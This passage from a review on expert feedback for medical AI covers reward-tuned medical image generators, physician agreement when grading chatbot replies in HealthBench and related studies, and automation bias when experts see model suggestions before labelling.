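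The automated evaluations did not always agree. On skin images, the average alignment score rose from 0.376 without a reward to 0.417 with it. But when another medical model checked the images against the checklists, the pass rate rose only from 58.0% to 58.6%. Similarity to a checklist's text is an imperfect measure of whether an image meets each item, since the score can rise while a required feature is still missing.

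Chung and colleagues also trained a generator on preference pairs in the style of *Doctor Approved*, but used a different medical model to choose the preferred image in each pair. On skin images, the generator's alignment score was 0.331, lower than without any feedback. This suggests that the benefit depends on who or what applies the checklist, but it does not overturn the earlier result, because the set-up differed from the original in several ways.

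### Radiologist feedback that did not help

Prakash and colleagues had four radiologists score about 200 sets of four artificial chest X-rays from 0 (low quality) to 5 (high quality). They used the scores to retrain their generator by direct preference optimisation. A pneumonia classifier trained on a tenth of the available real images had an F1 score of 0.110. Adding images from the original generator raised the score to 0.146, but adding images from the retrained generator raised it only to 0.118.

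The apparent harm may be partly chance, because each figure averages only two runs. The same paper reports two figures for the classifier trained on real images alone, 0.110 in this comparison and 0.095 in another. The 0.028 difference between the two generators is less than twice that 0.015 gap. The safest reading is that the feedback did not measurably help the classifier.

Prakash and colleagues blame the small number of radiologists, but what the experts were asked to judge may matter more. Four radiologists scoring about 800 images would have produced roughly 3,200 scores, not far below the 3,936 marks from a single pathologist that led to a large gain in the bone-marrow study. The pathologist checked whether a cell had the features of its type, while the radiologists rated quality on a general scale. An X-ray can score high for sharpness and realistic anatomy even if the pneumonia is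 too faint for a classifier to learn from.

Without expert ratings of the final images, nobody can tell where the method failed. The generator may never have learned the radiologists' preferences, in which case more scores might solve the problem. It may also have learned them, but the images they preferred were no more useful for detecting pneumonia. In that case, researchers would need to ask the radiologists different questions.

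Replacing the radiologists with an automated judge did not help much either. In a separate experiment on five chest conditions, a medical image-and-text model selected the artificial images that best matched their disease labels, and the researchers retrained the generator on them. The classifier's F1 was 0.290 with the retrained generator, compared with 0.289 with the original. Training the classifier directly on the selected images reduced its F1 to 0.258, which Prakash and colleagues attribute to having fewer and less varied images.

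### Marking where an image is wrong

In all these medical projects, the feedback applied to the whole image. If a pathologist rejects a cell because of its nucleus, its correctly coloured cytoplasm also gets a low weight. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used more specific feedback for general image generation. Its training data came from 27 annotators, who rated images and marked the regions that looked implausible or did not match the prompt.

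ImageDoctor learned from these labels to produce four scores for an image and two maps of its flaws. It first draws boxes around suspect regions, then writes an explanation, then gives the scores and maps. On held-out images, its scores had an average correlation of 0.741 with people's ratings, compared with 0.586 for the previous best model.

The maps allow each part of an image to receive its own reward:

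reward at a pixel = reward for the whole image + reward for that pixel

The training program compares this reward at each position with the average at that position across several images made from the same prompt. If a portrait is good except for a hand with six fingers, the reward falls mainly around the hand, so training changes how the generator draws the hand more than how it draws the face. Guo and colleagues report that using ImageDoctor as a reward improved generation quality by 10% over rewards that give one score per image.

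This result concerns everyday images and general preferences, so it does not show that a specialist would accept the images or that a diagnostic classifier would learn more from them. Applying the method to medicine would also require experts to mark flaws consistently. This takes longer than giving each image a single rating, and it may be difficult where boundaries are unclear. Even the senior radiologists in Multusch and colleagues' study had an average Dice score of only 0.63 when outlining pneumonia. For faults with clear edges, such as a misshapen nucleus, region labels could give the generator much more information than a single rating. For a hazy patch on an X-ray, a written reason might be more reliable than an outline.

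## Studies of agreement between experts who judge model outputs

A model trained or tested on one expert's labels is held to that expert's standards, so developers need to know how often a second expert would give the same label. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, includes one of the largest public collections of model outputs that were each judged by several experts.

### How physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria

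*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) consists of 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for marking a model's replies to them. The criteria came from 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

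Physicians wrote most of the criteria to fit one conversation each. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply to every conversation of a given type, so physicians also had to agree on the type. When a user's message might describe an emergency, physicians classed it as emergency, non-emergency or conditional, meaning that the urgency depends on facts the user hasn't given. According to *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), exactly one class had majority support in 453 of 482 such conversations.

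The wording of a criterion can still lead experts to disagree. For conditional emergencies, the criterion requires a reply to ask for the missing facts before deciding, but HealthBench's explanation of it also accepts a reply that says what to do in each situation. A physician who follows the wording would therefore fail some replies that a physician who follows the explanation would pass.

Some of the conversation-specific criteria contradict each other, because several physicians wrote them and nobody reconciled the results. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for use in Japan, and more than a third of the problems it corrected came from the original benchmark. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant asks how to feel less groggy. One criterion takes off 10 points for advising her to skip or split doses without consulting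 her psychiatrist, and another awards 7 points for suggesting that she might do so. Elsewhere, a criterion takes off 8 points for telling a user what to do as the emergency services arrive, even though this is good advice.

### The grading data

OpenAI also collected physicians' judgments of whether models' replies met the 34 consensus criteria. Each case combines a conversation, a reply and one criterion. 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most often on criteria about asking for missing context (30.0%) and least often on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%).

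These figures imply that any two physicians who graded the same case both marked the criterion met about 66% of the time, both marked it not met 12% of the time, and disagreed 22% of the time. Raw agreement is therefore about 78%. Because most labels are "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.38. When one physician marks a criterion as not met, the other agrees only about half the time, so a developer looking for failures would get a very different list from each physician.

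### The GPT-4.1 grader and the physicians

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to grade replies automatically, and checked its grades against the physicians' judgments. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 over the "met" and "not met" labels was 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) independently reran the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. Depending on the theme, the grader ranked between the 51st and 88th percentile of physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains medical language models, scored each physician against the others who had graded the same case and got 0.672. The automated grader therefore matches a physician's label slightly better than another physician does.

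A grader that agrees with physicians only as often as they agree with each other could be making as many mistakes as one physician. If every case has a right answer and each physician independently finds it 87% of the time, two physicians would agree on about 78% of cases, as they do here, but a perfect grader would agree with each of them 87% of the time. A single grader would also repeat its habitual mistakes across the whole benchmark, while the physicians on a panel have different habits.

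*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) suggests that physicians' disagreement mechanically caps the grader's score at about the level GPT-4.1 reached. The published figures allow a higher score. A grader that knew both labels and marked every disputed case as not met would score about 0.87. Under the simpler assumption that each physician is right 87% of the time, a perfect grader would score about 0.79.

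The grading set also covers only the consensus criteria, while most of a model's HealthBench score depends on criteria written for single conversations. A grader can treat the two differently, so close agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria doesn't guarantee sound grading of the rest. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.698 against physicians on the consensus criteria, about as well as GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* then used Gemma to grade replies from a model that OpenAI had already scored with GPT-4.1. Gemma's scores for the model were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full benchmark but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria.

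In a study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians judged one reply in each conversation against the conversation-specific criteria. They gave the same label on 75.6% of 911 criteria (kappa 0.51). The total scores calculated from their labels differed by 0.235 on average for the same reply, on a scale where a reply that meets every positive criterion and has no faults earns 1. One physician's score for one reply is therefore a rough measurement, though averaging over many replies makes a model's overall score much steadier.

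In that study, the researchers compared the nine automated graders with the final, adjudicated labels but compared the physicians with each other, which made all nine graders appear to beat the physicians. Against the adjudicated labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, slightly above the best grader's 0.851. That comparison favours the physicians, because their labels helped to produce the final ones. A fair test would compare both with labels from a third group.

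### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, separate the unwanted variation in professional judgments into three kinds:

- **Level noise** is a difference in overall strictness. One physician fails 30% of replies and another fails 15% of the same replies.
- **Pattern noise** is a difference in how individuals react to particular cases. Two physicians fail the same number of replies, but one is strict about drug interactions and the other about missing referrals.
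- **Occasion noise** is a difference within one person. A physician passes a reply on Monday and would have failed it on Friday.

Each kind of noise has a different remedy. A developer can correct for level noise by comparing each physician's average with the group's. Occasion noise shrinks if the same physician judges a case several times. Reducing pattern noise requires more physicians per case, or a shared rule for how to treat drug interactions.

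Borgohain and Mariathas looked for these kinds of noise in the HealthBench grading set. They coded each label as 1 for met and 0 for not met, and fitted the model

label = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + residual

They then measured how much each part varied.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
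| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share, which corresponds to level noise, is small. Its standard deviation is about 0.066, so a physician who is one standard deviation more lenient than average marks replies as met about 7 percentage points more often. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disputed their cases.

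### How much of the residual is disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as pattern and occasion noise and conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural". But their model has no term for the individual case, so even when both physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the replies goes into the residual.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of pattern and occasion noise. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, so here it is 0.22 / 2 = 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% due to differences in physicians' leniency leaves about 58% for pattern and occasion noise. Another 23% or so of the total is variation between cases on which the physicians agreed.

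Part of that 58% comes from using yes-or-no labels. Two physicians may both consider a reply borderline, but if one puts it just above the line and the other just below, their labels count as complete disagreement. The median number of graders is also two, which is too few to distinguish a reply that divides physicians evenly from one that most would judge the same way. If 90% of all physicians would pass a reply, a random pair would still disagree 18% of the time.

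Factors that explain little of the variance can also make a large practical difference. In a second analysis, which predicted whether physicians would disagree, the criterion explained only 3.9% of the variance, but this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in disagreement rates between criteria. Physicians would disagree in about 31% of cases on a criterion one standard deviation above average, and in about 14% on a criterion one standard deviation below. Rewriting the most disputed criteria could therefore still be worthwhile.

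Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on those in between. This is plausible, but it partly follows from the arithmetic, because the researchers measured a reply's quality by how often physicians had passed it. If every physician has the same probability p of passing a reply, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The pattern would therefore appear even if physicians passed each reply at random with probability p. When the researchers left the case out of the quality measure, the variance explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

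Attempts to predict disputes from the length and wording of the texts, and separately from numerical representations of their meaning, had little success. This is weaker evidence of an unavoidable limit on agreement than it seems, because the prediction target was usually whether one particular pair of physicians disagreed, which is partly luck. The analysis does show that individual leniency matters little on these criteria, and nobody has yet found a good predictor of disputes. To find the limit, researchers would need more graders per case and some physicians to grade the same case twice.

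### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The most useful result concerns 8,526 cases from conversations that physicians had separately sorted by the kind of uncertainty involved.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

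An odds ratio of 2.55 means that the odds of a dispute in conversations with missing context, 28 to 72, are 2.55 times the odds in conversations with no uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the categories explain only 3.4% of the variance, but the association is large in practical terms. If conversations with missing context had been disputed as rarely as those with no uncertainty, this set would have had about 31% fewer disputes.

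Adding the missing facts might not achieve all of that. HealthBench assigns consensus criteria by type of conversation, so physicians graded the ambiguous conversations against different criteria from the others. It may be harder to judge whether a reply asked for enough information than whether it told someone to go to hospital. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a patient's age, medicines and history to half of the ambiguous conversations and having physicians grade the same replies against the same criteria. Some benchmark questions are meant to be incomplete, because they test whether a chatbot notices what is missing. For those, the criterion could specify which facts a good reply must ask for.

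In cases of genuine medical uncertainty, physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, so the result does not measure whether they agreed on the right treatment. They can agree that a reply acknowledged uncertain evidence even if they would treat the patient differently.

### Agreement on other tasks

Several studies have measured agreement on medical answers outside HealthBench's grading set. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 matching decisions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether models' answers were correct. For *MeditronFO*, 200 clinicians compared pairs of answers and chose the better one or a tie. The table combines these results with the earlier ones. The figures for HealthBench and *ClinConsensus* are calculated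 from their published rates.

| Study | Judgment | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench grading set | Met or not met, shared criteria | 78% | 0.38 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Met or not met, mostly specific criteria | 76% | 0.51 |
| *ClinConsensus* | Met or not met, mostly specific criteria | 77% | 0.54 |
| German clinical questions | Correctness of an answer | 80–89% | 0.56–0.66 |
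| *MeditronFO* | Better of two answers, or a tie | Not given | 0.22 |

Raw agreement on the met-or-not-met tasks is nearly the same, and close to the 71–77% OpenAI reported for its mental-health clinicians. HealthBench's kappa is lower mostly because a larger share of its labels are "met". The clinicians comparing whole answers agreed much less, and were unanimous on only 576 of 1,325 pairs. To choose an answer, they must weigh accuracy against clarity, safety and length, and each clinician can weigh these differently. Reward models for chatbots are often trained on this kind of label. But the pairs may also have been closely matched, so the low kappa isn't proof that comparison is a worse method.

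Agreement also depends on which model's replies the experts judge. In *ClinConsensus*, macro-F1 between the two groups ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's replies to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's. The disputed replies were often broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Different physicians graded different models, which may explain part of the range. Still, a developer should measure agreement again when a new model writes in a different style.

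For ratings on a scale, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items. It can describe a single rater or the average of a panel, and the panel's figure is always higher if the raters agree at all. Five experts rated diagnoses and prescriptions for *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), which reports values from 0.748 to 0.940 for the panel's average. The corresponding figure for one expert is

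single rater = panel / (k − (k − 1) × panel)

where k is the number of raters. With five raters, the range becomes 0.37 to 0.76, so the study supports relying on the panel more than on any one member.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists agreed little, despite a detailed rubric and 90 minutes of joint practice, with single-rater correlations from 0.087 to 0.295. These correlations suggest more disagreement than the ratings themselves, which were typically about half a point from the average for each reply. Most replies scored near 4, and when replies differ little, small differences between raters can sharply lower the correlation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar difficulty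 with lopsided ratings in the validation of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk.

### Judging sentences or whole answers

A long answer can contain one wrong sentence among ten good ones, and physicians may differ on how much the wrong one should count. Judging each sentence separately might remove that source of disagreement. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, tested this with 100 questions from users of a health app. Each question had three answers, one by a physician and two by language models. Six physicians judged whole answers and up to six sentences sampled from each, with three physicians per answer. They judged six answers again at the end of the study. The ranges in the table reflect two ways of combining the sentence marks.

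| Quality | Kappa between physicians, whole answer | Kappa between physicians, sentences | Self-agreement, whole answer | Self-agreement, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 | 97% | 86% |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 | 86% | 64% |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 | 47% | 67% |

Rating single sentences instead of whole answers seems to help physicians judge correctness, because they can check one claim at a time against medical knowledge. It makes relevance harder to judge, because a sentence explaining how a drug works may look irrelevant alone but prepare the reader for the advice that follows. Risks are hard to judge either way, since the most serious fault is often a missing warning. A criterion such as "warns against taking this drug during pregnancy" works better here than a general rating of sentences or answers, because it states which warning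 to look for.

The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement depends only on the number of possible marks:

kappa = (Po − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c)

Here Po is the observed agreement and c is the number of possible marks. Nearly all the sentences were correct. If two physicians each marked a random 3% of sentences as wrong, they would agree on 94% of sentences. With three possible marks, Randolph's kappa would be 0.91 even though their choices were unrelated, while Cohen's kappa would be zero. A convincing test would include enough wrong sentences to show whether physicians find the same ones.

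Whether raters judged whole answers or individual sentences also changed which answers scored best. Physician-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated by sentence, while the models' answers scored above 0.9 both ways. Physicians wrote shorter answers, so Bologna and colleagues suspect that whole-answer raters mistook detail for accuracy. Judging six sentences took almost twice as long as judging the whole answer (460 seconds against 239). Judging three sentences gave similar results to judging six and took about as long as rating the whole answer.

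### One expert at two times

Repeated judgments by the same person can separate occasion noise from lasting differences between experts. In *CQA-EVAL*, different physicians gave the same mark for a whole answer's correctness about 83% of the time, while individual physicians repeated their own mark 97% of the time, which suggests that their standards were stable but somewhat different. For communicating risks, self-agreement was only 47%. If the kappa of 0.24 comes from the same three-point marks, physicians agreed with each other 49% of the time, about as often as with themselves. Most of that disagreement would then be occasion noise, and asking more physicians would mainly add inconsistency rather than new perspectives. The self-agreement figures rest on six answers per physician, or 36 repeats in total, so they are only a first indication.

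Experts can also be inconsistent when they repeat a difficult diagnosis. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this kind of inconsistency, called occasion noise, could make up 20–40% of the unexplained variation in HealthBench. This is a guess, because no physician in the HealthBench set graded the same case twice. In Hisada and colleagues' study, the main automated grader also changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it judged the same replies against the same criteria again.

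Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed one reader over a much longer period. The reader divided English translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". The reader did this three times per myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries were fairly stable, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.73 depending on the myth, but the labels were not, with a kappa between 0.17 and 0.29.

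In two of the myths, a later reading often went through the same functions but started them one segment earlier or later. The reader had invented the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. But the scheme named the functions without defining them, and neighbouring stages of a story are easy to confuse. An expert marking where a chatbot conversation goes wrong could likewise find the same turning point in two readings months apart, but call it "missed risk" the first time and "poor referral" the second.

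Shvets also proposes treating unstable labels as a sign that a person, not a model, did the work, since three language models repeated their labels more consistently. One reader is too little evidence for such a check, which would also penalise careful experts who work from clear definitions. The models ran almost simultaneously, while the reader waited weeks or months. Shvets argues that the delay cannot explain the gap between boundaries and labels because it was the same for both. But the reader can use cues in the text to find where a scene ends, and has to reconstruct what a label meant, so time could affect labels more.

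### Error or information

Researchers disagree about what to do when experts still differ. Many treat the difference as error and try to remove it with clearer guidelines, more votes or adjudication. The evidence for this view is strongest where an expert overlooked a fact or the instructions were faulty. Google's retina specialists changed their grades after colleagues pointed out microaneurysms they had missed, so there is no reason to train a classifier to preserve the earlier grades as a minority opinion. Developers also learn nothing about medicine from disputes caused by contradictory criteria like those in HealthBench.

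Clear criteria can also produce agreement on sensitive subjects. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinicians helped define how a chatbot should respond to users with symptoms of psychosis, and people applying those definitions reached substantial agreement. These raters were apparently not specialists, so the result shows that people can apply the rules consistently but doesn't show whether psychiatrists would choose the same rules. The German study offers weaker support. Adding one more physician's rating settled 91.6% of 2,770 undecided answers, but an extra vote breaks most ties even when it is wrong.

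The opposing view is that an item often has no single correct label. Aroyo and Welty made this case in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), arguing that disagreement can reveal an ambiguous item, a vague guideline or a real difference between people. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank likewise treats variation as a normal property of labelling, and other researchers have proposed training and testing models on the full distribution of labels. Such a test can distinguish a model that gives an answer no expert supports from one that gives an answer a third of them support, whereas scoring against the majority vote counts both as wrong.

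Jafari and colleagues provide the best case for this view among specialists, because they interviewed the psychiatrists as well as measuring their disagreement. One psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, another asked whether a reply would encourage the person to seek help, and the third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. They disagreed most sharply about whether a chatbot makes its limits clear. The third psychiatrist, C, gave 332 of 360 replies a 2 out of 5 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A accepted a reply if it recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A rated 4, and averaging those scores to 3 would represent neither psychiatrist's standard.

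Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve such differences. Three people are too few to establish that, and because the interviews came after the ratings, the psychiatrists may have given reasons for scores that came from habit. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every quality, but later takes C's high scores for harm to mean that C saw more danger than the others. If 5 was the best score, C saw the least danger. The abstract states that suicide-related replies produced the most disagreement, but the study's own figures show slightly more for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

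The dispute about disclaimers also fits both views. If a guideline required each reply to disclose that it comes from an AI, A and C would give nearly the same labels, but this would not show which psychiatrist is right about what users need. A company releasing one chatbot still has to choose a rule. Writing the rule down makes that choice visible, while averaging the two standards hides it. The company could later change the rule based on evidence about how users react to disclaimers.

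Adjudication suits questions with a checkable answer, such as those about dosage or local facts. In Hisada and colleagues' study, none of 54 replies to a user with chest pain met a criterion that required Brazilian emergency numbers, but 48 met it once the criterion named Japan's 119. If the user's country is stated, experts don't need to vote on which number is correct. Keeping the distribution of experts' judgements makes more sense for questions such as how directly to ask someone about suicidal thoughts, where a cautious approach and a more conversational one can both be good practice.

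Keeping a distribution is useful only if researchers can estimate it and the views behind it are stable. Two labels per case, as in most of HealthBench, are too few to estimate one, and an expert who would answer differently next week doesn't represent a distinct school of thought. A study could test both conditions by having ten or so experts label the same replies twice, several weeks apart, then read one another's reasons and label them a final time. A change between the first two rounds reflects occasion noise, while a change made because a colleague points out a missed drug interaction is an error corrected by adjudication. Only the differences that remain after both steps are worth giving a model as a distribution.

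## Experiments on how a model's suggestion changes an expert's judgment

In most of the agreement studies, experts judged each reply without seeing someone else's verdict. Many labelling projects instead fill in a model's answer and ask the expert to correct it. The resulting label counts as the expert's own, but the expert might have chosen a different one without the suggestion. Clinical researchers have studied this problem in detail, because radiologists and pathologists already work with software that marks suspicious areas. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept automated suggestions without enough scrutiny.

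### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

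In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) added a comparison without AI. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with a commercial detection program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The program raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. The table shows how often readers graded a mammogram correctly and how often they rated the site of a false alarm as certainly normal.

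| Reader's experience | Mammograms: correct after a right suggestion | Mammograms: correct after a wrong suggestion | Brain scans: certainly normal, without AI | Brain scans: certainly normal, with the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Experience helped in both studies, but the mammography figures probably overstate the harm. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of right suggestions rather than the damage from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The brain-scan study had only three readers at each level of experience. Two of its radiologists said they would feel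 compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, a motive that someone labelling data does not have.

A program can also mislead an expert by failing to flag a problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with prompts from a commercial program. On cancers the program had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On normal cases with a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

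These experienced readers seem to have resisted false alarms but relaxed when the program flagged nothing. However, the session with AI always came second, and if the readers had become less willing to call a case suspicious by then, that would explain both changes. The eye-tracking data offer some support for automation bias, but the readers looked only slightly less often at the missed cancers (0.44 fixations per second against 0.47).

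Marking a dangerous reply "safe" before an expert sees it is the labelling equivalent of a program that gives no warning. Most replies are safe, so an expert gets used to approving that label, and nothing on the screen prompts a closer look.

### Measuring the pull of a suggestion

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a suggestion moves it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer)

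If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees a suggestion of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model similar to the formula above, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence grew when the experts had limited time, and more experienced experts relied on it less. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after inaccurate advice. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not rule out because no group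 repeated the task without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards advice (a weight of about 0.5) when the advice is independent of the first estimate. A patient benefits if the combined estimate is more accurate. But a label meant to test a model should not depend on that model's answer, so an expert who uses the suggestion sensibly can still spoil the test.

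Some trials report much lower rates of harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI assistance made pathologists' answers worse in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met a strict definition of adopting the AI's error. These are percentages of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and so couldn't mislead the pathologist. To predict how often experts will catch a model's mistakes, a developer needs to know what share of its wrong suggestions they accept.

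In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, so only 3% of decisions got worse. But the physician was right at first and the model was wrong in only 48 decisions, and in 17 of those (35%) the physician gave up the correct answer.

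The physicians also rated whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When they thought a source supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The gap suggests that citations can make a wrong answer much harder to reject. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, and a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously.

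### Labels filled in before the reviewer starts

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions affected labelling by 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, five workers read each of 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

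| Suggestions | Average seconds per quote |
|---|---|
| None | 54.3 |
| Plain text | 78.0 |
| Text labelled as AI | 78.8 |
| Already highlighted | 66.2 |

The suggestions didn't save time. Any extra time taken by workers who saw them may have gone into rating how helpful they were, which those workers also had to do. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' radiologists took 24% less time with AI. Software that points to a spot on a scan can shorten the search, but a worker has to read a short quote in full with or without a suggestion.

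The suggestions raised the share of GPT-4's proposed themes that the majority of workers chose from 40% to 81–87%. They also raised the number of quotes labelled with the theme "basing decisions on data" from 4 to 19, which could change a health department's view of why people got vaccinated.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' majority labels to test GPT-4. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text, although its answers were the same in both tests. With the open-weight model Llama 3.1, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

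The higher scores do not prove that the assisted labels were worse, since some suggestions may have reminded workers of themes they had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, a model identified clues that annotators had missed, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian". But GPT-4's labels matched Llama's more closely (F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels matched those of the unaided workers, so the suggestions may have shifted workers towards an interpretation that the two models shared. Deciding which labels were better would have required a separate panel of experts who had seen no suggestions.

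Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might be less easily influenced than crowd workers. Evidence on specialists who label text is scarce. In *ROBoto2* (2025), experts edited a model's assessments of clinical trials, but the researchers left measuring the model's influence on them for future work. The best evidence therefore still comes from the clinical experiments, which suggest that expertise reduces a suggestion's influence but seldom removes it.

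### How a model comes to grade itself

Once accepted suggestions enter a test or training set, a model's errors can reinforce themselves. In the following invented example, experts working alone would label all 100 chatbot replies correctly.

1. Model A labels each reply safe or unsafe, and is right on 70.
2. The experts review its labels. They keep the 70 right ones, correct 15 of the wrong ones and accept the other 15.
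3. The developer uses the reviewed labels as a test. Model A now appears to be 85% accurate instead of 70%, because the test counts 15 of its mistakes as correct.
4. Model B is right on 80 of the replies, and its errors are unrelated to model A's. It matches 68 of the 85 correct labels and 3 of the 15 wrong ones, so it scores only 71%. The developer keeps model A.
5. The developer trains the next version of model A on labels produced in the same way. The new version learns the accepted mistakes and suggests them to the next group of experts.

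Checking whether reviewers agree would not expose the problem, because several experts may have accepted the same suggestion. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, five unaided workers unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's proposed themes, compared with 38% when the form highlighted the themes in advance. A project manager could easily mistake this higher agreement for better work.

A developer can detect score inflation caused by suggestions by having experts label a random part of the test set without them. If model A scores 85% on the assisted part and 70% on the unassisted part, most of the gap probably comes from the suggestions. About 200 replies in each part would be enough to detect a difference that large.

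### When assistance helps

Experts also make mistakes by ignoring good suggestions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted group.

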